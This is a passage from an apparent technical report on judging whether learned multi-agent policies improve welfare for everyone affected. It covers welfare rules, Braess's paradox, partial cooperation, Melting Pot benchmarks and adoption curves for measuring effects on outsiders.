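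The choice of unit and zero also limits what an evaluator can report. Saying that the total rose by 30 percent, from 40 to 52, makes sense only if all parties share a meaningful zero. Without one, the evaluator can still compare gains and report that B adds 13 and A adds 12.

### Rewards, welfare and people without rewards

Even rewards in a common unit may measure welfare poorly. A designer writes a reward to make an agent learn, and may add bonuses for exploring or penalties for unequal results. Including these in the total counts training aids as part of welfare. Rewards are also often proportional to money or output, while each additional unit usually benefits a person less. If the insiders in option A are already rich, their extra 20 may do them less good than the 8 would have done the outsiders.

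Outsiders often have no reward, so someone has to estimate what they gain or lose. Surveys, purchases and travel choices all give some evidence, but each has its own bias. For example, what people would pay to avoid noise depends on their income as well as on how much the noise bothers them. It helps to work out how wrong an estimate can be before the result changes. Suppose the last two parties are residents, and a survey puts their loss under option A at 4 each. Under the sum, A passes as long as each resident loses less than 10. Under the Nash product, it passes only if each loses less than 5. If the true loss could be anywhere between 3 and 6, A still passes under the sum but might fail under the Nash product.

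*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), an early study of learning agents, shows how much a total of rewards can miss. The agents are in a simulated orchard, and each agent's reward is the number of apples it collects. Apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. If the agents strip a patch, no apples grow back there for the rest of the episode. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. Being hit doesn't directly reduce an agent's reward, but the agent can't collect apples while it is out.

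Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can adequately describe such a system, and introduced four measures to multi-agent learning:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total reward of all agents per time step |
| Equality | One minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns |
| Sustainability | The average time step at which agents collect rewards |
| Peace | The average number of agents that are not out of the game |

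At first the agents wandered at random and collected plenty of apples. After about 900 episodes they had become good enough at harvesting to strip the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as at first. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and eventually rose slightly above their starting levels, while peace steadily fell. The agents had learned to knock one another out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at a time and let the apples grow back.

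Judged by efficiency alone, this would look like a full recovery. Whether it was one depends on what being out of the game represents. The lost apples may be all the harm if it represents an idle robot, but the rewards leave out much of the harm if it represents a fishing crew that rivals have driven off the water. Equality also fell when the researchers added walls that made it easier to keep others out of part of the orchard. The first agent to learn to guard an area could then take most of the reward for a long time.

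These measures also have limits. Sustainability rises whenever agents collect later, even if they collect no more in total. Peace depends on a beam that exists only in this game, so anyone evaluating another system has to work out which harms that system's rewards omit. All four measures cover only the agents in the orchard.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Different rules sometimes lead to the same conclusion. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models on AgenticPay, a benchmark of 160 negotiation tasks in which buyers and sellers agree on a price and on terms such as delivery time or the length of a lease. The same model plays both sides. Each party's utility is its gain in money, including the value it places on the terms, divided by the largest possible joint gain. The benchmark's own score combines the Nash product with bonuses for reaching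 a deal and a discount for delay.

| Model | Sum (at most 1) | Nash product (at most 0.25) | Minimum (at most 0.5) | Benchmark score (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.54 | 0.075 | 0.148 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.060 | 0.119 | 35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.064 | 0.126 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 0.35 | 0.043 | 0.083 | 25.1 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.29 | 0.044 | 0.085 | 22.9 |

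Gemini comes first in every column. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Claude on the benchmark's score but behind it under all three standard rules, because Claude more often ran out of time without a deal. The order of Qwen and InternVL also depends on the rule. These changes in rank mean little, since over three repeated runs the benchmark scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude averaged 35.4 and 34.9, with standard deviations of about 1.

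The definition of utility mattered more than the welfare rule. When Liu and colleagues rescored the same contracts assuming that extra amounts of a term bring diminishing benefits, Claude's Nash product rose to 0.071 and Gemini's fell to 0.068, which put Claude first. The agents had negotiated under instructions that valued the terms differently, so this doesn't show that Claude would win if both had known the new values. Still, it shows that a ranking can survive a change of welfare rule yet depend on an assumption about what people want. The researchers wrote the preferences in this benchmark, but in a deployed system someone would have to estimate them.

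### When agents follow different rules

The choice of rule can also affect how agents behave. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that different companies train separately, each to cooperate according to its own idea of the common good. In one game, two players choose between Bach and Stravinsky. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently.

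Bach gives the larger sum of payoffs, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky gives the larger minimum, 2 against 1. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, whose product of 4.5 is higher than the 4 from either fixed choice. Each plan is cooperative under some reasonable rule. But if one agent maximizes the sum and the other maximizes the minimum, both get nothing, the worst result under all three rules.

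Stastny and colleagues tested this with learning algorithms that cooperate well in games with one obvious cooperative outcome, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In those games, agents usually cooperated even with partners they hadn't trained with. In games like the one above, performance fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same welfare rule and sharply when they followed different ones. In a more complex game, some agents mistook a partner's different rule for cheating and punished it. A developer who tests agents only with copies of themselves would miss these failures.

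The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable rules and let them switch when a partner seemed to be following another. This greatly improved cooperation, and coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common. The drawback is that an agent that accepts either the sum or a rule that penalises inequality will follow the inequality rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else. These were small two-player games in which both sides knew each other's rewards, so the experiments show how such failures arise but not how often they would occur between deployed agents.

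For the same reason, the researchers scored each result under more than one rule. For each rule, they measured the improvement over complete failure as a share of the largest possible improvement, then used the highest share as the score. This suits the question of whether the agents cooperated at all, but it is too lenient for deciding whether everyone affected is better off, because a result can get full marks under the sum while one party gets very little.

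### One rule or several

Reporting the results under several rules helps readers see what a verdict depends on. If a change passes under the sum, the Nash product and the minimum, readers with different values can accept it. If it passes only under the sum, the case for it rests on large gains to a few. Option B is an example, though it also passes the closely related Kaldor-Hicks test.

But an evaluator who has seen the results can pick whichever rule gives the preferred answer, as with the boundary of the affected set. The insiders could defend option B by its sum, their critics could attack option A by its minimum, and both would have calculated correctly. Committing to one rule before seeing the results prevents this. The rule may still be a bad one, though, and a single figure hides the disagreement that readers may want to judge for themselves.

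The two approaches are compatible. The evaluator can name one main rule beforehand, based on what is comparable across the parties, and fix the units, the zero and any weights. The evaluator can then report the results under the other rules as checks, along with each party's gain or loss. A reader who rejects the main rule can use these individual figures to apply another, and can see that option A's higher total comes with a loss of 4 for each outsider.

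## Checking what theory already says about the case

An evaluator who has chosen an affected set, a baseline and a welfare rule can sometimes use theory to tell whether a local gain will also be a global one. The answer depends on how each agent's actions change the other agents' payoffs. But most of the theory describes equilibria, which learned policies don't always reach.

### When every agent has the same payoff

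In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same return. Warehouse robots play such a game if each robot's reward is the number of parcels the whole fleet ships. A change that raises one robot's return raises every robot's return equally, so no robot can gain at another's expense.

When agents share the same return, a local gain is also global only if that return covers everyone affected. If the three sellers in the opening example pooled their profits and split them equally, they would have a common payoff, but it would be highest at the cartel's quantity, which leaves buyers worse off than competition would.

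Learning can also go wrong in these games, because a change that helps when the other agents keep their behavior fixed may not help when they all change at once. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow door, and both earn 1 if exactly one of them goes through and 0 otherwise. While both wait, either could raise the shared return by going. If both learn to go at the same time, they block the door and still earn 0.

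### Potential games and Braess's paradox

In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its action and the others keep theirs, that agent's payoff changes by exactly as much as the potential does:

uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = Φ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

Here uᵢ is agent i's payoff, aᵢ and a′ᵢ are its old and new actions, a₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's actions, and Φ is the potential. If agents with a finite number of actions change one at a time, each raising its own payoff, the potential rises at every step. It can't rise forever, so the agents end in an equilibrium.

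In a common-payoff game, the potential is the shared payoff. In other games, it may have little to do with welfare. The three-seller market has a potential equal to 12 times the total quantity, minus the sum of the squares of the three quantities, minus the sum of the products of each pair. It is 48 under the cartel, 52 after one seller breaks away and brings 4 units, and 54 when all three compete. The sum of profits and customers' surplus also rises, from 54 to 64 to 67.5, so in this market selfish steps away from the cartel benefit sellers and customers taken together.

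Local gains are bad for the whole in a road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. In a common version, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End each take x/100 minutes when x drivers use them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B each always take 45 minutes. The drivers split evenly between the two routes, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

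Then the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs about 40 minutes instead of 65. Others follow until all 4,000 use the shortcut, and everyone needs 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver wants to go back, because either old route would now take 85.

| Drivers using the shortcut | Minutes by shortcut | Minutes by an old route | Total driver-minutes | Potential |
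|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 260,000 | 220,020 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 258,750 | 208,148 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 260,000 | 197,525 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 320,000 | 160,040 |

Drivers want to spend less time, so each selfish switch lowers the potential here. The potential adds up the delays on each road as if drivers had entered one at a time and each had met only those already there. It therefore leaves out the delay that each driver causes the earlier ones. If each driver's reward were instead the difference they make to total travel time, selfish switches could only reduce that total.

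The table also shows that whether the gain is global can depend on how many drivers use the shortcut. When 500 drivers use it, they save 20 minutes each, everyone else loses 2.5, and total travel time is slightly lower than before. A trial that stopped there would show a global improvement. With more than 1,000 users, total travel time is higher than without the shortcut, and with 4,000 every driver is worse off.

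### What learning agents do on Braess's network

*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) studies a repeated game on this kind of network and notes that the game has a potential function, so agents who keep switching to their best response reach an equilibrium. This requires them to know their best response and to switch one at a time. Learning programs usually meet neither condition.

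Some trained agents still end up where the theory predicts. *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems* (2021) used deep reinforcement learning to train up to three programs that each directed part of the traffic, and their total cost came close to the predicted equilibrium cost.

Q-learning can do better than the equilibrium. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) put 100 Q-learners on a Braess network where a trip costs 1.5 at the optimum and 2 in equilibrium. The learners tried a random route 1 percent of the time. Their average cost moved in cycles, dropping suddenly towards the optimum and then creeping back up. The cycles arise because each learner updates its estimate only for the route it has just taken, so its estimates for the other routes go out of date. When the learners also updated those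 other estimates at the same rate, the cycles disappeared.

The average cost was lowest when every program learned fast, putting a weight of about 0.6 to 0.8 on its latest trip. But if everyone else's program uses 0.6, a single designer does best with about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues found no common setting that a single designer would do best to keep, and when designers choose for themselves, most of the improvement over the equilibrium disappears. A simulation in which all agents share one setting could therefore show a gain that wouldn't last if competing developers chose their own settings.

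The paper calls these cycles collusion because the players do better than in equilibrium. On a road network where only the drivers matter, this kind of collusion is a global improvement.

Learners may also share the gains unequally. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated commuters who start from two places on a Braess-like network. When one group learned faster than the other, its trips were still shorter at the end of the simulation, although the total inefficiency was about the same as with equal learning speeds. They also modelled the Amsterdam metro, where the equilibrium is as efficient as the optimum. They calculated that, at equilibrium, a hypothetical new line would cut the gap in average travel cost between western and eastern commuters from 13.75 to 4.52. But when the simulated commuters learned at different speeds,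 they sometimes never reached that equilibrium, and the slower learners had longer trips.

### Why repairing one fault can make things worse

The shortcut does harm only because drivers pay nothing for the delays they cause. With a toll worth 22.5 minutes, just 500 drivers would use the shortcut, and total travel time would improve. The new road therefore helps only if the city also makes another change, such as charging this toll.

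Reaching the best outcome usually requires several conditions to hold at once. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster argued that if one of these conditions can't hold, meeting more of the others may lower welfare.

Suppose each unit the three sellers bring to market causes pollution that costs their neighbours 6. The market now has two faults, because the sellers may collude and they don't pay for the damage. The table gives the sum of profits, customers' surplus and any charge the sellers pay, minus the damage.

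| | Sellers pay nothing for damage | Sellers pay 6 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 18 | 13.5 |
| Three competing sellers | 13.5 | 16.9 |

The unregulated cartel sells 6 units, which happens to be the best quantity because any further unit would be worth less to customers than the damage it causes. Breaking up the cartel lowers the total by a quarter, and so does making it pay for its pollution. But if the sellers already pay for the damage, breaking up the cartel raises the total.

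The theorem doesn't predict whether a given repair will help or harm the system as a whole. To work that out, the evaluator has to know which faults remain and how they interact, and with learned policies the list of known faults is rarely complete. A reward that leaves out something people care about is itself a fault, and retraining one group of agents can change what the others learn.

### When every group cooperates internally

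Cooperation within a group is also a partial repair, because members take account of their effects on one another but still ignore their effects on outsiders. Beaudry, Cahuc and Kempf (2000), in *Is it Harmful to Allow Partial Cooperation?*, worked out when this makes the players worse off. They compared three situations: everyone acts alone, every group cooperates internally while the groups compete, and everyone cooperates. The result depends on two spillovers: how a player's payoff changes when other members of its group do more, and how it changes when members of other groups do more.

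Suppose many teams of agents look for software bugs on a shared computer cluster. An agent that puts in effort a gains 6a − a²/2 from its own work. It gains another 4 for each unit of its teammates' average effort, because they share what they find. Each unit of average effort in the other teams changes the agent's payoff by t, which is positive if the teams publish their findings and negative if their jobs slow one another down.

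An agent acting alone chooses an effort of 6. A cooperating team chooses 10, because it counts the benefit to teammates. If everyone cooperated, they would choose 10 + t. Each agent's payoff is then:

| Effect of other teams' effort (t) | Everyone acts alone | Teams cooperate internally | Everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 54 | 70 | 72 |
| −1 | 36 | 40 | 40.5 |
| −5 | 12 | 0 | 12.5 |

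With t at +2, both spillovers are positive. Teams that cooperate move effort in the right direction, but not far enough. With t at −5, each team works harder to benefit its members but slows all the other teams, so everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Beaudry and colleagues prove that internal cooperation can be the worst of the three situations only if the two spillovers have opposite signs. It must be the worst if, when everyone cooperates, the spillover between groups is also larger than the one within them. Opposite signs alone are not enough, since cooperation still helps when t is −1. The spillover between groups is the sum of all outsiders' effects, so it can be the larger one even if each outsider's effect is tiny.

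One of their examples concerns neighbouring towns that use each other's public facilities, while national taxes pay much of the cost. Two towns that plan together count the benefits to both but only a small part of the cost. They therefore build more than they would separately, which can leave the whole country worse off.

These results assume identical players, groups of equal size that all cooperate, a single equilibrium in each situation, and spillovers that keep their signs over the relevant range of activity. Learned policies can break any of these assumptions. Agents trained by different companies differ in skill, and a cluster with spare capacity may become congested once the agents learn to use it more heavily. The results also count only the players' payoffs, so an evaluator has to add the effects on everyone else.

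### When only some agents cooperate

Often only one group cooperates. Suppose only two of the three sellers collude. The pair then acts as one seller, so the market in effect has two competitors. The pair brings 4 units in total, and the third seller also brings 4.

| | All three compete | Two collude |
|---|---|---|
| The two colluding sellers | 18 | 16 |
| The third seller | 9 | 16 |
| Customers | 40.5 | 32 |
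| Total | 67.5 | 64 |

The colluding sellers lose, so their collusion isn't even a local improvement. They hold back supply to raise the price, and the third seller responds by selling more. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds described the same effect for company mergers in 1983.

If the third seller kept bringing 3 units, the pair would bring 4.5 between them and earn 20.25. A simulation that freezes the third seller's policy would therefore show a gain of 2.25 for the pair, but the pair would lose 2 once the third seller adapted.

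The opposite happens when sellers of similar but distinct products compete by setting prices. Suppose there are three sellers, production again costs nothing, and each sells 22 units, minus 3 times its own price, plus the sum of its rivals' prices. When all three compete, each charges 5.50 and earns 90.75. If two collude, they charge 7 and the third raises its price to 6. The two earn 98 each and the third earns 108. All the sellers gain, while customers pay more for every product. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether outsiders will offset the group's change or follow it.

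Quérou (2026), in *Group-level cooperation*, builds this distinction into a model of two equally large groups, only one of which cooperates. The model separates the effect of one agent's activity on another's payoff from its effect on how active the other wants to be. Suppose two teams of two agents write parts of the same software. An agent in team A that does an amount of work x gets

4x − 2x² + xB + ey + 2B

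where B is team B's total work, y is the teammate's work, and e is the effect of that work on the agent. The term xB means that each team's work makes the other's more productive, and the term 2B is a direct benefit. Team B's agents have the same kind of payoff. Only team A learns to cooperate.

| Effect of a teammate's work (e) | Payoff of each agent in team A | Payoff of each agent in team B |
|---|---|---|
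| −3 | falls from 10 to 8 | falls from 10 to 4 |
| +3 | rises from 22 to 28 | rises from 22 to 32 |

In the first row, teammates get in each other's way, perhaps because they share one test machine. When team A cooperates, its agents each cut their work from 2 units to 1 to spare each other. This makes team B's work less productive, so its agents cut back from 2 to 1.5. Team A loses more from team B's cutback than it gains from less interference among its own agents. In the second row, teammates help each other, so cooperation leads both teams to work more, and everyone gains.

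Quérou finds that cooperators can also lose when each group's activity discourages the other's, as when sellers compete by choosing quantities. In all these cases, the cooperators would do better to commit in advance not to cooperate, even if the commitment cost them something.

When the groups influence each other strongly, cooperation by one of them can leave the game with several equilibria or none, even if it had exactly one before. Learning agents might then reach different outcomes in different training runs, or never settle. An evaluator who finds this in the model shouldn't rely on a single run.

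### When sellers respond to better shopping agents

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) shows that an agent that helps a person choose better may not make even that person better off if sellers adjust their prices. In the paper's model, a store shows two of three competing products, A, B and C (from highest to lowest quality). Without AI, shoppers compare only those two and give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, which in equilibrium is the price. An AI agent considers all three products and picks the best one for each shopper at the posted prices.

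Their price formulas allow a worked example. Suppose the products have qualities of 4, 3 and 1 and cost nothing to make. Shoppers value each unit of quality at anywhere from $0 to $100, evenly spread, but without AI they act as if quality were worth half as much to them. If the store shows A and B, their prices are about $31 and $12. Once all shoppers use the agent, the prices rise to about $60 and $21, and C costs about $3. Sellers had kept prices low because shoppers undervalued quality, and the agent doesn't undervalue it. The averages per shopper are:

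| | Value of what shoppers buy | What they pay | Shoppers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, store shows A and B | $191.7 | $22.5 | $169.2 |
| No AI, store shows A and C | $165.3 | $45.3 | $120.0 |
| Agent chooses among all three | $191.3 | $43.0 | $148.3 |

At the old prices, choosing better between A and B would gain the average shopper about $2. After sellers change their prices, the average shopper is about $21 worse off than without AI. Nearly all of that $21 goes to the sellers and the store, so the total hardly changes. The insiders, here the agents and their shoppers, lose as a group even though each agent makes the best choice for its own shopper.

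If the store had shown A and C instead, the same agent would leave the average shopper about $28 better off. The agent would then add a good product that shoppers couldn't see before, and the prices of both A and C would fall.

Guo and colleagues also model an assistant that recommends each shopper's two best products and leaves the final choice to the shopper. Some shoppers become worse off even though their best product, A, is on the list and costs less than before. They used to buy A when they saw it next to C. When they see A next to B, the price difference stands out more, so they switch to B and lose more in quality than they save.

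The model assumes that the AI assistant knows exactly how much each shopper values quality, that each seller charges everyone the same price, and that prices reach an equilibrium. For some settings of the assistant, no equilibrium with fixed prices exists. Real shopping agents have to infer what people want and will sometimes be wrong, while sellers that learn by trial and error may reach other prices or take a long time to adjust. In the worked example, a trial that ended before sellers changed their prices would show the $2 gain but not the $21 loss.

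## Testing learned policies in simulation, with outsiders measured

A simulation can often settle a case that theory leaves open, because it records the payoff of every agent, inside or outside the group under test. The evaluator can also rerun the same situation with more or fewer agents adopting the new behaviour. But common benchmarks for learned policies score only the insiders, so an evaluator testing for a global improvement has to score the outsiders too.

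### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot is a set of tests for agents that have to deal with strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) explains its purpose using the example of a self-driving car maker. The maker can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, and the share may change from day to day. The cars have to drive well in both cases, among drivers they never met in training.

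Each test, called a scenario, combines a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the physical world, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents the researchers trained separately. The agents under test, called the focal population, can practise in the substrate without limit, but they meet the background population only in the test and can't learn during it. The first version had more than 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to over 250 scenarios on more than 50 substrates.

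In this report's terms, the focal players are the insiders and the background players are the simulated outsiders. The main score is the insiders' average return. If m of the N players are focal, it is

Score = (1/m) Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

Here E[Rᵢ] is player i's expected return, and cᵢ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a background player, so the sum excludes outsiders' returns.

| Mode | Who plays | What it tests |
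|---|---|---|
| Visitor | A minority of focal players among background players | Often, whether newcomers can pick up the local conventions |
| Resident | A majority of focal players with a few background players | Usually, whether the group's cooperation survives contact with strangers |
| Universalization | Copies of one focal policy in every place | What happens if everyone behaves that way |

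Universalization can expose a weakness that training hides. In one chemistry game, players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. One type of agent did well with its training partners but badly when copies of a single policy filled every place. Some agents had specialised and depended on the others to do the rest.

### What the main score leaves out

Leibo and colleagues chose the insiders' average because they wanted one clear measure for comparing algorithms. Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total return of all players wouldn't work across the whole set of games, because it is always zero in those where one player's gain is another's loss. These are good reasons for a test of skill, but the score can also reward insiders for taking from outsiders.

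Several scenarios use versions of the orchard that Perolat and colleagues studied, where a patch stops growing apples once players have stripped it. One version has two entrances, so two players can hold the orchard by guarding them. In one scenario, five insiders meet two outsiders who harvest with restraint. Letting the outsiders in wouldn't ruin the orchard, but Agapiou and colleagues note that the insiders do better by keeping them out. In other scenarios the outsiders would strip the trees, so excluding them again raises the insiders' score but could also raise the total.

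Agapiou and colleagues also mention a fairer solution for a similar orchard, where the agents would take turns harvesting. This might bring in just as many apples with less inequality, but the lower inequality wouldn't raise the score, because an average doesn't depend on how the insiders divide what they collect.

Both versions of Melting Pot propose the average return of the background players and the equality of their returns as secondary measures. Leibo and colleagues suggest that harm to background players may indicate how trained agents would affect people. They tried both measures on three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version that learned from its own reward and a prosocial version that learned from the group's average reward.

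On average, outsiders earned more alongside prosocial agents, except in the chemistry and cooking games, where prosocial agents had failed to learn the task. In a version of Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way, prosocial agents greatly raised the outsiders' average return but made their returns slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think returns became less equal because not every outsider found a prosocial agent to exploit.

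On the main score, by contrast, the prosocial agents did worse overall than the selfish ones. The prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. Some of what they lost may therefore have gone to outsiders, but the main score counts that loss only as failure.

These results don't show whether either kind of agent harmed the outsiders, because they compare two kinds of newcomer with each other, not with a run without newcomers. They also leave out resident scenarios, which have too few outsiders for reliable averages, although a small minority may be the easiest to exploit. The equality measure counts negative returns as zero, so two outsiders who end with 5 and −20 get the same equality score as two who end with 5 and 0.

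An evaluator also cannot add the published scores to get a total. Leibo and colleagues rescale the scores separately for insiders and outsiders, setting the worst agent to 0 and the best to 1, so the two scores no longer share a unit. Computing a total requires the original returns.

Two later contests also ranked entries by how the agents under test performed. In the Melting Pot contest, 23 teams entered agents that played 51 unfamiliar scenarios. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used these labels to estimate each entry's abilities. High-scoring entries stood out in scenarios that didn't require these cooperative abilities, while some low-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning entry relied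 on hand-written rules for each substrate.

Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading entries gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't rewarded. Some of the abilities were tested in only a few scenarios, so the estimates for individual entries are uncertain. Still, a high score in this contest is weak evidence that an agent cooperates well and no evidence that outsiders benefit.

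*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest that applied the visitor and resident modes to language-model agents, which talk and act in situations described in text. All 25 teams had to use the same small model, Gemma 2, and the average score was 0.43 on a scale from the lowest possible result to the highest.

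The organisers tried to design most of the situations so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for everyone involved. Where they succeeded, a high score for the agent under test means that the other players benefit too, but this depends on who counts as involved. In one situation, workers decide whether to strike together for higher wages. A successful strike benefits all the workers, including any who stayed at work, but the boss has to pay the higher wages.

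### Plotting an adoption curve

To test for a global improvement, the evaluator can vary only the number of adopters. In the baseline, all N agents use the old policy. The evaluator then replaces one agent with an adopter, then two, and so on up to N. At each step, the evaluator runs many episodes and records the average return for insiders, the average return for outsiders, and the total. Plotting all three against the share of adopters gives the adoption curve.

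Visitor scenarios fall on the left side of this curve, resident scenarios on the right side, and universalization at the right-hand end. But connecting Melting Pot's published results wouldn't produce a proper curve, because the background population often changes between scenarios.

Two invented examples show why the whole curve matters. Both have eight agents that each get 10 at the start, for a total of 80. In the first, trading agents learn to query a shared price feed more often. Each agent that does this gets fresher prices but slows the feed for everyone. In the second, delivery agents learn to report blocked streets on a shared map. An agent that reports loses 2 because of the time it takes, and each of the other seven gains 1.

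| Adopters | Price feed: each insider | Price feed: each outsider | Price feed: total | Map: each insider | Map: each outsider | Map: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 80 | – | 10 | 80 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | 76 | 9 | 12 | 90 |
| 4 | 12 | 6.5 | 74 | 11 | 14 | 100 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 5 | 73 | 13 | 16 | 110 |
| 8 | 9 | – | 72 | 15 | – | 120 |

A pilot with two adopters is misleading in both cases if it measures only the adopters' returns. With the price feed, the two adopters gain 40 percent, but once all eight agents adopt the behaviour, each gets 10 percent less than at the start. With the map, the two adopters lose 10 percent, although full adoption would raise everyone's return by 50 percent.

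Recording the outsiders corrects the sign of both results, but it doesn't show that the price-feed adopters will eventually lose their own gain, or how large the map's benefit could become. The evaluator also has to use totals instead of comparing averages. In the price-feed pilot, each insider gains 4 and each outsider loses only 2, but there are three times as many outsiders, so the total loss is larger than the total gain.

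The curves also help predict whether a behaviour will spread. When six agents query the feed more often, each of the other two gets only 5 and could get about 10 by joining them. The behaviour can therefore spread until everyone is worse off, and after that no agent gains by stopping alone. The map has the opposite problem, because an agent that stops reporting always saves 2. When everyone else reports, it gets 17 instead of 15, so getting every agent to report would probably require a rule or a payment.

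Group averages can mislead when agents move between groups. When the number of price-feed adopters rises from two to four, the insiders' average falls by 2 and the outsiders' by 1.5, but the total falls by only 2. The two new adopters moved from the worse-off group to the better-off one and gained 4 each, which offsets most of the others' losses.

The first few points on a curve may also suggest the wrong trend, as they would in the Braess example. Testing both ends and several points between them reduces this risk.

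Some further choices affect whether the curve can be trusted:

- **Starting places.** In some orchard scenarios, certain players start inside a room of apples that is easy to defend. If the adopters always start there, the advantage of the place will look like an effect of the behaviour. The evaluator should rotate adopters through all the places and compare each place with its own baseline.
- **The mix of adopters.** If one company will deploy a single policy, copies of that policy give the right test. If users will run several differently trained versions, the simulation should mix them in the same way.
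- **Outsiders who adapt.** Melting Pot's background players don't learn during a test. In the three-seller market, the gain from a two-seller cartel disappeared once the third seller adapted. A second curve, with outsiders that keep learning, shows whether a gain survives their response.
- **People without agents.** At the right-hand end of the curve, the simulation has no outsiders left. If all three sellers adopt the cartel's policy, the curve shows their higher profit but not their customers' loss. The simulation has to include such people even though they have no policy to replace, or the evaluator has to estimate their losses separately.

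A single set of training runs also isn't enough, since results for learned policies can change with the other players and the random seed.

### Games that separate helping from harming

An adoption curve may show that outsiders lose, but not whether insiders could have made the same gain without harming them. Testing this requires a game in which insiders can gain either with or without harming outsiders.

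One Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, already separates several effects of an action. According to *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, its five players can eat four kinds of mushroom:

| Mushroom | For the eater | For the other four together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Orange | 0 | Destroys red mushrooms | – |

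An agent that eats blue mushrooms gives up its own reward for the others. Eating green mushrooms is harder to interpret. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) points out that a selfish agent does best by eating red mushrooms while the others eat green or blue ones. But if all the others eat red, the selfish choice is green, because otherwise the mushrooms would run out. An agent that switches from red to green may therefore be responding to the other players without becoming more generous.

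The mushroom game has no teams. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv introduced a game in 2008 that separates helping one's own group from harming another. Each player gets some money and can keep it or pay it into either of two pools. Both pools benefit the player's group at a cost to the player, but one of them also takes money from the other group. Suppose there are three players on each side and a token is worth 2 to a player who keeps it. The payoffs might then be:

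| Use of one token | The player | Two teammates together | The other group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pay into the harmless pool | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Pay into the harmful pool | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 |

The player's group gets 3 from either pool, so its returns can't be used to tell which pool its members use. The harmless pool raises the total from 2 to 3, and the harmful pool reduces it to 0.

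In an older version of the game, players could contribute only to the harmful pool, so a contribution might show loyalty to their own group or hostility to the other. When players could choose between the pools, they put almost all their contributions into the harmless one. Letting teammates talk before the game increased contributions to the harmless pool but not to the harmful one.

Learning agents might behave differently. If their reward is the group's return, they have no reason to prefer either pool, and their choice may be an accident of training. If their reward depends on beating the other group, they have a reason to choose the harmful pool, because each token there increases their group's lead by 6, compared with 3 in the harmless pool. The evaluator can test how strongly agents avoid harm by gradually raising the group's payoff from the harmful pool and recording when they switch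 to it.

### Group favouritism in language-model agents

Language-model agents can be given a goal, such as beating the other group, directly in a prompt. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) tested whether rivalry between teams makes such agents more cooperative. Six copies of the same model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5. The table shows how often agents cooperated in three kinds of tournament.

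| Model | No teams | Two teams, matches only between teams | Two teams, everyone plays everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 reasoning | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

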